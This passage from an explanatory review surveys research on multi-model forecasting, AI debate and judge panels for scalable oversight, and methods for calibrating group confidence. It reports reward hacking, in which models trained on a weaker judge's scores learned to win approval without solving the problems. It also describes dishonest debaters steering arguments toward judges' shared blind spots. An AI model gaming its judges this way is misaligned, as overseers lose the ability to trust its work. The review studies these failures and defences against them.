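- In a pipeline, one copy of Claude Opus 4.6 did research, the next analysed it and the last made the forecast. This had the best Brier score of the five set-ups, 0.153, because its calibration error was only 0.013, well below that of debate and averaging. Its discrimination was 0.109, about the same as averaging's.
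- In another set-up, a planner gave parts of the question to specialists and combined their answers. This had the highest discrimination, 0.112, but also a calibration error of 0.025, for an overall score of 0.162.

The pipeline's result suggests that a group can become better calibrated without its members criticizing one another's forecasts, but the differences between set-ups weren't significant either. The pipeline cost $0.36 per question, compared with $0.23 for debate and $0.10 for averaging, and the market price alone scored 0.152.

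The results also varied by subject. On economics questions, debate scored 0.241, averaging 0.196 and the pipeline 0.120. On sports questions, debate and averaging tied at 0.166. Each subject had only about 17 questions, so these figures are more useful for deciding what to test next than for choosing a method. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming the overall difference between debate and averaging would take roughly 2,000 questions or more.

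Web search was off in this experiment, and every member had access to the same market data, so debate was unlikely to bring in missing facts. The result may not apply to groups whose members can each do their own research.

### How well do models forecast now?

AI forecasters have improved enough that results from 2024 or early 2025 are a poor guide to their current accuracy. In early 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. Metaculus picked the bots from a field of 173 by their results on other questions.

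In 2026 the bot team scored −1.25 against the professionals, where zero means equal accuracy. This means the bots gave the actual outcomes roughly 1% less probability than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025 their score was −20.03, equivalent to about 18% less. The 95% confidence interval for the 2026 score runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so it is unclear whether the professionals were still ahead.

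This was also an unplanned comparison of forecasting with and without discussion. The professionals could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments, while Metaculus combined the bots' forecasts without letting them communicate. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot individually, yet the two teams finished almost level. Pooling may have improved the bots' accuracy more because the professionals had already learned from each other and so had fewer independent errors left to cancel out. The teams differed in too many other ways to treat this as a test of discussion.

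Adding bots helped only up to a point. Metaculus found that teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 against the professionals, compared with −4.51 for the top bot alone. Larger teams did worse because each additional member came from further down the rankings. A team of four scored best, but the differences among small teams could be due to chance.

Metaculus surveyed the makers of about 41 bots and found no significant link between a bot's score and whether it combined several forecasts, mixed different models or criticized its own reasoning. Bots that mathematically pushed their forecasts toward 0 or 100% did somewhat worse (a correlation of −0.30), but this wasn't significant after correction for the 33 features in the survey. Makers who used these techniques may have differed from the others in skill or choice of model, which could hide a real benefit.

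Results on ForecastBench suggest similar progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in mid-2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning to produce the final forecast. It was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

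The superforecasters last gave predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute must estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Cassi's rank also doesn't show how much the final model contributes, because the system has its own research process and improved its searches during the year. Alur and colleagues' results suggest that such a model could make the forecast worse than a simple average if it only rereads what the others wrote.

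## Can panels of models be trusted to judge other AI systems?

Anyone can score a forecast once the outcome is known. When one AI system judges another's work, there may be no outcome to check the judgment against, so people have to rely on the judge's verdict, its stated confidence or agreement among several judges.

The need for AI judges comes from scalable oversight, the problem of how to reward an AI system for good work when people can't efficiently tell whether the work is good. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for people who can't tell from reading it whether it will run. AI judges would also save human effort. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists limited human attention as one of five bottlenecks in supervising AI.

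### Two debaters and a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers while a weaker judge, either a person or a model, picks the winner. The judge doesn't have to know the answer, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Some questions are too complicated for a judge to follow even with this help. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) is about recursive versions of debate, in which the debaters break a problem into simpler ones.

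Experiments usually compare two-sided debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks questions. Debate has done best when the debaters have information the judge lacks. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate can beat consultancy on questions about a passage that only the debaters can see, because they bring out the relevant evidence. Earlier tests in areas such as mathematics and coding found smaller gains. A later summary, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), reports that debate beat consultancy once the judge was above a certain level of ability. In one successful pairing, Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged, but the difference in ability between them is much smaller than that between a superhuman system and a person.

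Developers can also use the judge's verdicts to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Zachary Kenton and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Models trained directly on the judge's scores learned to win its approval without solving the problems properly, which is called reward hacking. Training through debate reduced reward hacking. However, the team thinks debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Limiting the length of their arguments prevented this but left critics less room to explain a subtle error.

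### Debate helped people more than models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a NeurIPS 2026 paper, Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of claims about science and technology, with three turns each. One debate paired the true claim that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s with the false claim that the government funded research into them and concluded they weren't viable. Someone who believes that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably choose the false claim. About half of the judges held a false general belief of this kind, and the rest held a true one.

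The table gives the results for people. They rated their confidence from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("extremely"), so the last column is only a rough measure of overconfidence.

| What people did between their two answers | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% → 48.8% | 57.4 → 73.4 | 6 → 25 |
| Read a two-sided debate | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58.2 → 67.9 | 17 → 10 |
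| Discussed a debate they had already read | 63.0% → 62.2% | 65.8 → 71.1 | 3 → 9 |

Of the 92 people who read a debate, 19 switched to the right answer and four switched to the wrong one. Most of the improvement came from people with false general beliefs, whose accuracy rose from 20% to 44%.

This is good evidence that reading a debate corrected mistakes, but not that it made people reliable judges. Their final accuracy was 57.6%, close enough to 50% that the difference could be due to chance. The consultancy group finished about 9 points lower, but with groups this small, that difference could also be due to chance. The debate group improved more partly because it started 10 points lower.

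After reading a debate, 127 human judges discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. They became more confident but no more accurate. This fits older research on human groups, including Heath and Gonzalez's studies, where discussion had the same effect on people predicting sports results.

Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of three other commercial models changed by 3 points or less.

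Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information. The models had probably learned most of these facts in training, so they had less to gain. People learned more from the debates, but this doesn't show that they are better judges, because the models still finished well ahead of them.

Some small open models seemed to respond to the order of the arguments more than to their content. Gemma-3-4B was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true claim came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. A panel of copies of either model would have the same bias, and a debater able to choose its position could exploit it.

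### The case for a jury

In the abstract of the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that systematic errors by judges are a weakness of debate. Debaters can steer their arguments toward a judge's blind spots. Random mistakes would sometimes help the honest debater and sometimes the dishonest one, but a dishonest debater can learn to exploit a systematic mistake every time.

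Voudouris proposes a jury as a partial remedy. A debater who knows a single judge's blind spot can exploit it repeatedly, but to win over seven jurors with different blind spots, the debater needs an argument that fools at least four. If an argument has a 30% chance of fooling each juror independently, it will fool a majority of the seven only 13% of the time. This is an application of the Condorcet jury theorem, which *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes as the theoretical foundation of majority voting.

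The same calculation works against the jury when the jurors share a blind spot. An argument that fools each juror 80% of the time will fool a majority of seven 97% of the time, even if their remaining errors are independent. The jury is then a worse judge than any one of its members, and its large majorities make the verdict look safer. Voudouris acknowledges this limit and warns that aggregation can amplify shared errors.

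A good record on ordinary questions doesn't rule out such arguments. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, points out that even if a judge is wrong on only a small share of questions, debaters trained to win might steer almost every dispute toward those questions. The post suggests letting the debater who disputes a claim overrule the judge on a limited fraction of questions, so that a claim wins only if the case for it holds up despite the judge's mistakes. But someone still has to decide which set of questions to measure that fraction over, and the questions people normally ask may be very different from the ones trained debaters produce.

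Voudouris's jurors are people. Carro and colleagues tested whether models could take their place.

### Panels with implanted beliefs

The model panels had three or seven judges. Homogeneous panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while diverse panels drew on five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and also gave each judge a demographic persona. The judges separately read a debate and answered, then deliberated for three rounds and answered again.

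Carro and colleagues gave each judge a true or false general belief in its instructions. They told the judge to respond from that perspective and ignore its general knowledge, but to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. Claude Sonnet 4 was right about 85% of the time without these instructions but only 13% of the time with a false belief, and its accuracy fell to 8% after it read the debates.

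An implanted belief is a poor imitation of a real shared bias. A model told to believe that supersonic aircraft don't exist still has the facts from its training, and may be role-playing. The false belief could be easier to correct than a real one because the judge already has the correct facts, or harder because the judge may treat giving it up as breaking an instruction. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have interpreted their instructions as conflicting.

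The design also limits what a larger panel could achieve. In every panel, the majority belief had just one more supporter than the minority, and the majority was wrong in half the panels. If each judge had repeated its implanted belief, a vote would have been right on half the panels, whatever their size. Going from three judges to seven also shrank the majority from two-thirds of the panel to four-sevenths, so it's not surprising that larger panels weren't significantly more accurate under any procedure. A panel whose judges make their own errors might benefit more from extra members.

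The next table follows the judges in panels that didn't have to agree. The figures are averages over individual judges.

| Panel | Accuracy before deliberation | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 50.5% | 50.0% | 80.0 | 81.6 | 29.5 → 31.6 |
| Seven copies | 50.9% | 48.1% | 79.8 | 81.3 | 28.9 → 33.2 |
| Three diverse judges | 59.5% | 63.1% | 80.8 | 82.4 | 21.3 → 19.3 |
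| Seven diverse judges | 58.3% | 64.3% | 80.8 | 81.3 | 22.5 → 17.0 |

Deliberation made the homogeneous panels more overconfident and the diverse ones less overconfident. Only the 6-point gain in accuracy for the seven diverse judges was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Half of that gain recovered accuracy these judges had lost after reading the debate, before which they had been right 61.3% of the time.

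The benefit of diversity is also hard to interpret. The diverse panels differed from the homogeneous ones in both models and personas, so either could be responsible. Some of their judges also resisted the false beliefs better, so more of them had a right answer to share. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in diverse panels, so we can't tell whether the judges needed to deliberate.

#### What happened when judges had to agree

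Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus cut the panel's accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority gave up their answer 54% of the time under this rule, compared with 25% when they were free to disagree.

Much of the drop may come from scoring, because Carro and colleagues marked as wrong the 4.1% of panels that never agreed. This rule lowers accuracy only when a panel's initial majority was right. The overall drop was 19 panels out of 386, and about 16 panels failed to agree. If all 16 had started with a right majority, the scoring rule would account for most of the drop. A panel that reports no agreement gives users no verdict, but it does warn them, which is much better than a confident wrong answer.

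With three copies, voting reached 53.8%, 10 points better than forced consensus. However, about half of that gap already existed before deliberation, when the two sets of panels had done the same thing with slightly different prompts.

Judges without a consensus rule also moved toward the majority. In the panels of three copies, deliberation lowered the accuracy of judges with true beliefs from 97% to 85% and raised that of judges with false beliefs from 4% to 15%. These changes nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy barely moved. In homogeneous panels, lone judges with the right answer gave it up somewhat more often than lone judges with the wrong answer corrected it, but that difference could be due to chance. In diverse panels of seven, minority judges with false beliefs switched more often (27.8% of the time) than those with true beliefs (11.1%).

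### Losing the warning signal

The judges on these panels finished less confident than they started, which doesn't fit well with the idea that discussion makes models surer. Reading a two-sided debate lowered their average confidence by 3.3 to 4.7 points in every set-up. Deliberation restored only 0.5 to 1.6 points. Debaters, by contrast, tend to grow surer that they will win.

But after deliberation, the homogeneous panels' confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.44 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The diverse panels' was 0.59 and 0.61, which is still poor. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy among people who had read a debate. They were right 61% of the time overall and 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85.

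A panel can therefore lose its warning signal without becoming more confident. The average confidence of the seven copies fell from 84.6 before the debate to 81.3 at the end, while the panel's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 48.1%. Someone who monitored only the average confidence might have concluded that the panel had become suitably cautious.

Deliberation restored confidence almost only among judges with false beliefs, who gained 1.7 to 3.5 points. Judges with true beliefs changed by less than a point. This would have erased any small lead in confidence they had.

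It's unclear how well confidence predicted correctness before deliberation, when it mostly reflected the implanted beliefs. Matching a judge's belief added 10 points to its confidence in an answer, while being correct added only 3.5. Confidence therefore predicted correctness very well for judges with true beliefs (AUROC of 0.83 to 0.89) but was misleading for judges with false beliefs (0.10 to 0.37). Carro and colleagues report the two groups separately before deliberation but together afterward. With equal numbers of each, the combined AUROC before deliberation may have been only a little above 0.5.

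Judges with real biases might behave the same way, holding an answer confidently because it fits what they already think. If so, their stated confidence would be least useful on the questions where a shared bias misleads them.

### Errors that a jury can't see

Experiments without implanted beliefs have also found that extra model judges add little. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models was right 89.61% of the time, while its best member alone was right 89.55% of the time. When judges discussed their verdicts, no group matched its strongest member alone. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that debate improved little on an initial majority vote but consistently produced more unanimous wrong answers.

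Better ways of combining votes may not help much either. Kohli estimated that nine model judges were worth about two independent ones, and also tested established methods of weighting their votes. Even with access to the right answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

Afrin and Shihab prove that a panel cannot find a shared error by comparing its own scores. Suppose three judges each give an answer 7 out of 10. The answer might deserve a 7, or it might deserve a 5 and all three judges added two points for its confident tone. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires a check from outside the panel, such as running the answer if it is code.

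These errors matter more when a system is trying to please the panel. Suppose it writes K answers and submits the one with the highest average score. If v is the variance of the panel's average error, and that error has no overall bias and no unusually heavy tails, then:

expected overstatement of the chosen answer ≤ √(2v ln K)

If a single judge's errors have a standard deviation of one point, choosing the answer it scores highest out of 100 could inflate the score by up to 3.0 points on average. Averaging the scores of seven such judges, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, lowers that limit to 2.3 points. Adding an unlimited number of similar judges would lower it only to 2.1, because the shared part of the error never averages out.

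AI judges can also agree with each other while disagreeing with the people they stand in for. Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, asked researchers to rank feedback on their own papers. Those who recalled the report from their journal's referee usually placed it first, ahead of reports written by AI, and never last. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always placed the referee's report last. The researchers' preferences don't settle which report was best, but anyone who took the judges' agreement as confirmation of their ranking would have missed that the researchers disagreed.

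### Fifty experts from one model

A 2025 proposal would use a panel of copies in a setting where overconfidence could be especially costly. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, looked at how to put a probability on a claim such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Some of the supporting claims require a forecast, for example that a company would take its system offline within a day if it proved unsafe. To estimate these probabilities, they adapted the Delphi method:

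1. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini play experts in 40 roles, such as economist, futurist and policy analyst. A high randomness setting makes their answers more varied.
2. Each expert gives a probability.
3. If the standard deviation of the answers is below 10 points, the process stops. Otherwise, the experts see a summary of the group's figures and everyone's individual answers, then try again, for up to five rounds.
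4. The final figure is a weighted average that gives more weight to experts whose answers varied less between rounds.

Barrett and colleagues designed a procedure that other people can repeat and inspect, which is difficult with a few human experts in a meeting. On 100 Metaculus questions about events after the model's training data ended, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the site's human forecasts. But they were also less extreme, and good calibration doesn't show that the panel could tell likely events from unlikely ones.

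The experts' agreement is good evidence that GPT-4o-mini gives much the same answer under different job titles. It may also be weak evidence that the answer is right, because the experts disagreed more on questions they got wrong, though the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Barrett and colleagues suggest that the copies agree when a question resembles patterns in their training data and disagree when it doesn't. Disagreement would then be a useful warning, but the copies could still agree on a wrong answer if the patterns themselves were mistaken.

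Giving a copy of a model a role changes how it approaches the question but doesn't give it an economist's data or a policy analyst's experience, so fifty copies in different roles don't provide evidence from fifty experts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 in juries made from a single model. At those levels, fifty copies are equivalent to between 1.0 and 1.5 independent judges. Different roles might lower the correlation, but Barrett and colleagues didn't measure it.

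The procedure also helps create the agreement, because the experts see one another's answers and revise their own until the answers are close together or the rounds run out. A final spread of 9 points across fifty experts would give a standard error of only 1.3 points, but that figure measures how much the average would vary if the same model ran again, not how far the average is from the truth.

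Weighting experts by their steadiness could make matters worse. Dalkey found that people who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate, so favouring steady experts made some sense for his panels. But a copy of a model may be steady because it keeps making the same mistake. Taken literally, the formula gives unlimited weight to an expert that repeats the same number in every round.

Small shared errors can have large effects in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues examined a safety case fragment with seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If one model estimates all seven and is 3 points too optimistic each time, the true figures are 96.3%, and confidence in the whole fragment should be 77%. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but a shared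 bias shifts all seven estimates in the same direction.

A panel that stops when its answers are within about 10 points of one another can't reliably distinguish 99.3% from 96.3%. A test of 100 questions wouldn't easily reveal the difference either. Even if the panel gave 99.3% on every question, we would expect about one failure if that figure was right and about four if it was 3 points too high. Barrett and colleagues themselves expect such high confidence to be very hard to achieve, especially for claims about the future.

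A newer model would probably make better forecasts than GPT-4o-mini, but fifty copies of it would still share its mistakes. Barrett and colleagues suggest combining model and human experts, which could bring in knowledge that the copies lack. Their example includes the claim that monitoring detects every new kind of cyberattack within a day. A security engineer who has seen an attack go unnoticed for months could give the panel a specific reason to doubt that.

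## Which changes to the procedure keep a group's confidence in line with its accuracy?

Private first estimates, split evidence and mixed panels change the inputs to a group's discussion. Other remedies change how the group states, combines or acts on its confidence. Most of these require a set of questions with known answers, to check how often the group is right when its stated confidence is high.

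### Training models to state and use confidence

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* changes the counting model of debate so that each answer adds its stated confidence, rather than 1, to a member's count. If right answers tend to be stated with more confidence than wrong ones, belief in the right answer rises on average instead of staying level.

This example uses the five copies that start with a count of 2 for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one. The table shows their belief in the right answer when they read exactly the average mix of answers.

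| Rounds completed | Same confidence in every answer | 0.8 for right answers, 0.4 for wrong ones | 0.4 for right answers, 0.8 for wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | 46% | 34% |
| 2 | 40% | 51% | 30% |
| 3 | 40% | 54% | 27% |

The drift depends on how well the copies' stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not on calibration. If the copies state 95% for right answers and 85% for wrong ones, they are badly overconfident, but their belief in the right answer still rises slightly, to 41%, after one round.

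The last column is the main concern when members share an error. The theorem requires members to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones on the specific question they are debating, and good calibration across many questions doesn't guarantee that. If copies of a model are more confident in a misconception than in the truth, as people can be about Australia's capital, weighting their answers by confidence leads the group to the wrong answer faster.

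The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to give a confidence from 0 to 10 with each answer, using a reward based on log loss. They then rewarded the models for reaching the right answer after reading other group members' answers and confidence. The first training questions were so easy that the models were usually right with a confidence of 10 and learned little, so the researchers switched to 10,000 harder ones. Members also stopped engaging with one another during training, so they added a reward for phrases such as "I agree" and "skeptical". This reward gets members to mention each other, but it doesn't ensure that they weigh what they read.

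The procedure also makes the starting answers more varied by sampling ten and keeping five that include as many different answers as possible. With Qwen, this raised the share of groups that started with at least one right answer from 79% to 91%. But it can also shrink a correct majority. If eight of the ten answers are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, the selection keeps both wrong ones, so only three of the five are right. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, groups with varied starting answers but no confidence training scored about 2 points below a majority vote with both models.

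With both changes, the procedure beat a majority vote in all 16 comparisons, by 2.5 points on average. These comparisons included two sets of questions that weren't in the training data. The procedure also did 1.6 points better on average than the same procedure trained without the confidence reward. But it used 30 answers per question, while the majority vote used five.

There is less evidence on calibration. When the models answered hard questions alone, training raised their AUROC from about 0.6 to about 0.75. Their calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence, fell from 22 to 15 points for Qwen and from 26 to 17 for Llama. The paper also reports Brier scores of 0.05 and 0.07, which are hard to reconcile with its other figures because the lowest possible score with that AUROC and an accuracy of 50–58% would be about 0.09. The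 paper gives no calibration figures for the group's final answer, so we know that the groups became more accurate but not whether they became less overconfident.

### Passing confidence from one agent to another

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained agents for a different kind of teamwork, in which one agent answers part of a question and passes its answer to a second, along with a probability that the answer is right. The second agent can accept the answer or search for more evidence. All the agents are versions of Qwen3-8B. The system calculates the probability from the model's internal preference between a high-confidence marker and a low-confidence one, instead of asking the model to write a number.

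On questions that take several searches, this system was right 59.0% of the time, compared with 47.5% for one trained the same way but without confidence. Hiding the first agent's probability from the trained system cut its accuracy to 50.0%, so the second agent was clearly using it. When one agent reviewed another's mathematics, hiding the probability lowered accuracy by only about 1 point, because the reviewer could mostly judge the solution for itself. Replacing the probability with a random number misled the reviewer and lowered accuracy by almost 6 points.

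Fan and colleagues draw the same lesson from a second result, but this result supports it less well. They removed part of the calibration training from only the last agent, which combined two reports. Accuracy fell from 61.5% to 51.8%, below the 54.8% of a system that didn't use confidence. However, the reports the last agent received should have been as well calibrated as before.

The training greatly reduced overconfidence in the final answers. On the questions that take several searches, the Brier score was 0.195, compared with 0.450 without confidence training. On harder questions that needed three handoffs, it was 0.174, compared with 0.674. Accuracy on these was only 20%, so stating 20% confidence every time would have scored about 0.16, slightly better than the trained system. To score 0.674, the system without confidence training must have been nearly certain of answers that were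 mostly wrong.

Fan and colleagues also tested the training method from *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*. Its final confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.78 on the search questions but only about 0.52, barely better than guessing, when one agent reviewed another's work. Fan and colleagues may not have got the best out of a rival method, but the result suggests that the benefit of training may not carry over to every form of teamwork.

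### Combining reports from before and after the discussion

Developers who can't retrain their models can still change how they calculate the group's confidence. Elahi and colleagues use four reports from a two-member debate, one from each member before the discussion and one after it:

1. A correction fitted on questions with known answers recalibrates each report.
2. For each member, the system keeps the later answer only if the log-odds of the member's confidence rose by more than a set threshold. Otherwise it goes back to the first answer.
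3. If the two remaining answers agree, the system multiplies their odds. If they disagree, it picks the more confident answer and divides its odds by the other's.
4. It then shrinks the result, because the members' evidence overlaps.

Suppose one member answers yes at 70% before discussion and 75% after, while another switches from no at 60% to yes at 80%. In log-odds, the first member's confidence in its answer rises by 0.25 and the second's by 0.98. With a threshold of 0.5, the system keeps the first member's original 70% and accepts the second member's switch. Multiplying their odds gives 7/3 × 4, or about 9.3 to 1, a probability of 90%. Applying the typical discount of 0.65 as an exponent reduces the odds to 9.3^0.65, or about 4.3 to 1, a probability of 81%.

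The second step assumes that a large rise in confidence suggests the new answer is right. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found that confidence also rose after members changed their answers in debates that ended with a wrong answer, though by less than in debates that ended with the right one. The threshold will therefore allow some switches to wrong answers.

Elahi and colleagues tested the method on 30 pairs of open models. The table shows their results for self-reported confidence, averaged over five sets of questions.

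| Confidence figure | Calibration error (points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone, not recalibrated | 29 | 0.314 |
| One member after debate, recalibrated | 3 | 0.214 |
| Combined reports, no discount | 11 | 0.213 |
| Combined reports, with discount | 6 | 0.202 |

The simplest method, recalibrating one member's post-debate confidence, gave the best calibration, with an average gap of only 3 points between confidence and accuracy. The combined figure had a better Brier score because it better separated right answers from wrong ones.

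Most of that advantage came from using both members' reports, and very little came from the debate. Elahi and colleagues compared the full method with a version that combined only the first answers, without any discussion. The full method was better at ranking answers by reliability, by a median of 0.08 points with one way of measuring confidence and 0.45 points with the other. Only the second difference was statistically significant.

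### Passing unclear cases to a person

A group can also decline to answer. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Three different models debate a multiple-choice question and give a probability for every option. The system averages these probabilities and keeps every option above a cut-off. If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, it passes them to a person, and if none remain, a person reviews the whole question.

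The cut-off comes from questions with known answers. Suppose a group has answered nine of them, and these are the probabilities it gave to the right answers, from highest to lowest:

95%, 92%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 55%, 30%, 10%

To include the right answer at least 80% of the time, we take the number at position (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, which is 30%. If the new question is of the same kind, the probability of its right answer is equally likely to fall in any of the ten gaps before, between and after these nine numbers, and in eight of those gaps it is at least 30%.

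Suppose the group gives option A 75% and option B 15% on a new question. Only A passes, so the system answers A. If the group had given A 55% and B 35%, both would pass and a person would choose. Raising the target to 90% lowers the cut-off to the ninth number, 10%, so B would also pass in the first case and a person would choose there too.

The guarantee holds even if the members are not calibrated or independent. If they share an error, they also give low probabilities to right answers on the calibration questions, which lowers the cut-off. But the new questions must be interchangeable with the calibration questions, and the models, prompts and number of rounds must stay the same. The guarantee also applies only to a round chosen in advance, not to a system that stops as soon as one option remains.

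#### How many wrong agreements did it catch?

Wang and colleagues tested groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B with a 95% target. After three rounds of discussion, the members agreed on a wrong answer to 586 of 4,158 questions and on the right answer to 3,434. The system flagged 81.9% of these wrong answers and 31.9% of the right ones. These figures imply that setting aside the flagged answers would reduce the share of wrong answers among the unanimous ones from about 15% to about 4%, but a person would have to review 39% of the unanimous answers.

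The results behind the averages differ widely by subject. In law, the system flagged 97.5% of the wrong agreements but also 95.9% of the right ones, so it sent nearly every agreement to a person. In mathematics, it flagged only 11.4% of the wrong agreements. The members were unanimously wrong on about 5% of the mathematics questions, and a 95% target allows the system to miss 5%, so it can meet its guarantee while missing nearly all of these confident errors.

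High coverage also doesn't guarantee a low error rate among the answers the system acts on. Suppose the system passes 60 of 100 questions to a person, always with the right answer in the set, and acts on its own answers to the other 40, five of which are wrong. Coverage is 95%, but 12.5% of the answers it acted on were wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) aims to control that error rate directly.

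The cut-offs are evidence that discussion can make a group more confident in its wrong answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the cut-off fell from 7.7% before discussion to 1.0% after it, meaning that the group gave the right answer less than that probability on the worst 5% of questions. The cut-off fell on nine of the ten question sets, all except mathematics, even though discussion helped the groups settle many other questions correctly.

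A much simpler rule, which passed a question to a person whenever the leading answer had less than 95%, did nearly as well. It flagged 79.4% of the wrong agreements and 26.8% of the right ones. It needs no calibration questions but comes with no guarantee.

#### When the guarantee breaks

A cut-off set on models working alone can lose its coverage guarantee when it is used in a group. Hu and Su (2026) tested this in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* by showing four open models invented peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. Wang and colleagues avoid this mismatch by calibrating on the debate's own results, but their cut-off could still fail if a later group puts more pressure on its members than those used for calibration.

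*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) found that coverage can also be much lower than expected when developers make small technical changes after calibration, such as adjusting the randomness of a model's answers. Open-ended questions are even harder because a right answer can take many equivalent forms, so there is no fixed list of options to put in the set (*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, 2026).

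### Using a group to rate an answer

In an early study, *Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation*, Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found that discussion itself could improve calibration. In their method, Collaborative Calibration, six agents built on GPT-3.5 and two other models of its time first answered a question using different techniques, such as writing a program or breaking the question into steps. Six more agents then argued for these answers, with more agents assigned to the more popular ones. They rated one another's arguments and checked doubtful facts with a search tool. Each then read one argument for its answer and one against, answered again, and explained whether its confidence should change before giving a new confidence score. The group's confidence was the average of these scores.

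The method had the lowest calibration error on four of six question sets, most of which had 300 questions. On one set, Yang and colleagues also compared confidence before and after the discussion, and both calibration error and the Brier score improved. This is evidence that deliberation improves calibration, but they did not test agents revising alone, and the discussion also added fact-checking and new instructions about confidence.

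On a set of ambiguous questions, calibration error was half that of a method that compared repeated answers (0.026 against 0.052), but the Brier score was worse (0.126 against 0.098). The agents also treated agreement as evidence. One of them cited the group's unanimity as a reason to leave its confidence unchanged, even though all the agents in the discussion ran on GPT-3.5.

Pandey, Bardhan and colleagues (2025), in *Refine and Align*, adapted the method to questions about images and added calibration training. On a set of science questions, the training cut one model's calibration error from 0.232 to 0.058, and adding the debate lowered it only slightly further, to 0.055. On a set of medical images, debate without that training gave an error of 0.146, much lower than one of the models alone (0.375) but slightly higher than another (0.134).

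Later tests of ordinary debate were less encouraging. Pitre and colleagues, whose groups grew more confident even when they were wrong, advise against using models' self-reported confidence for calibration at all. Vamosi and Forkert found that their two models never stated confidence below 60% and rarely between 65% and 80%, so other members could learn little from the figures. The successes with trained or recalibrated confidence suggest that Pitre and colleagues' advice is too strong when labelled questions are available, but it is reasonable for confidence that nobody has checked.

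### What the remedies cost

The table shows how many questions with known answers each method used and approximately how many model calls it makes per question, not counting searches.

| Remedy | Labelled questions | Must they be the same kind of question? | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-trained debate | About 15,000 for the confidence training alone | Accuracy gains carried over to two new sets | 30 |
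| Confidence passed between agents | 9,000–13,000 per type of task | Gains carried over to new sets of the same type | 3–4 |
| Combining earlier and later reports | 195–2,354 per set | Yes, in the tests so far | At least 12 |
| Conformal prediction | About 400–680 per subject in the main test | Yes, the guarantee depends on it | 12 |
| Collaborative Calibration | A small sample, to choose the agents | Yes, in the tests so far | At least 36 |

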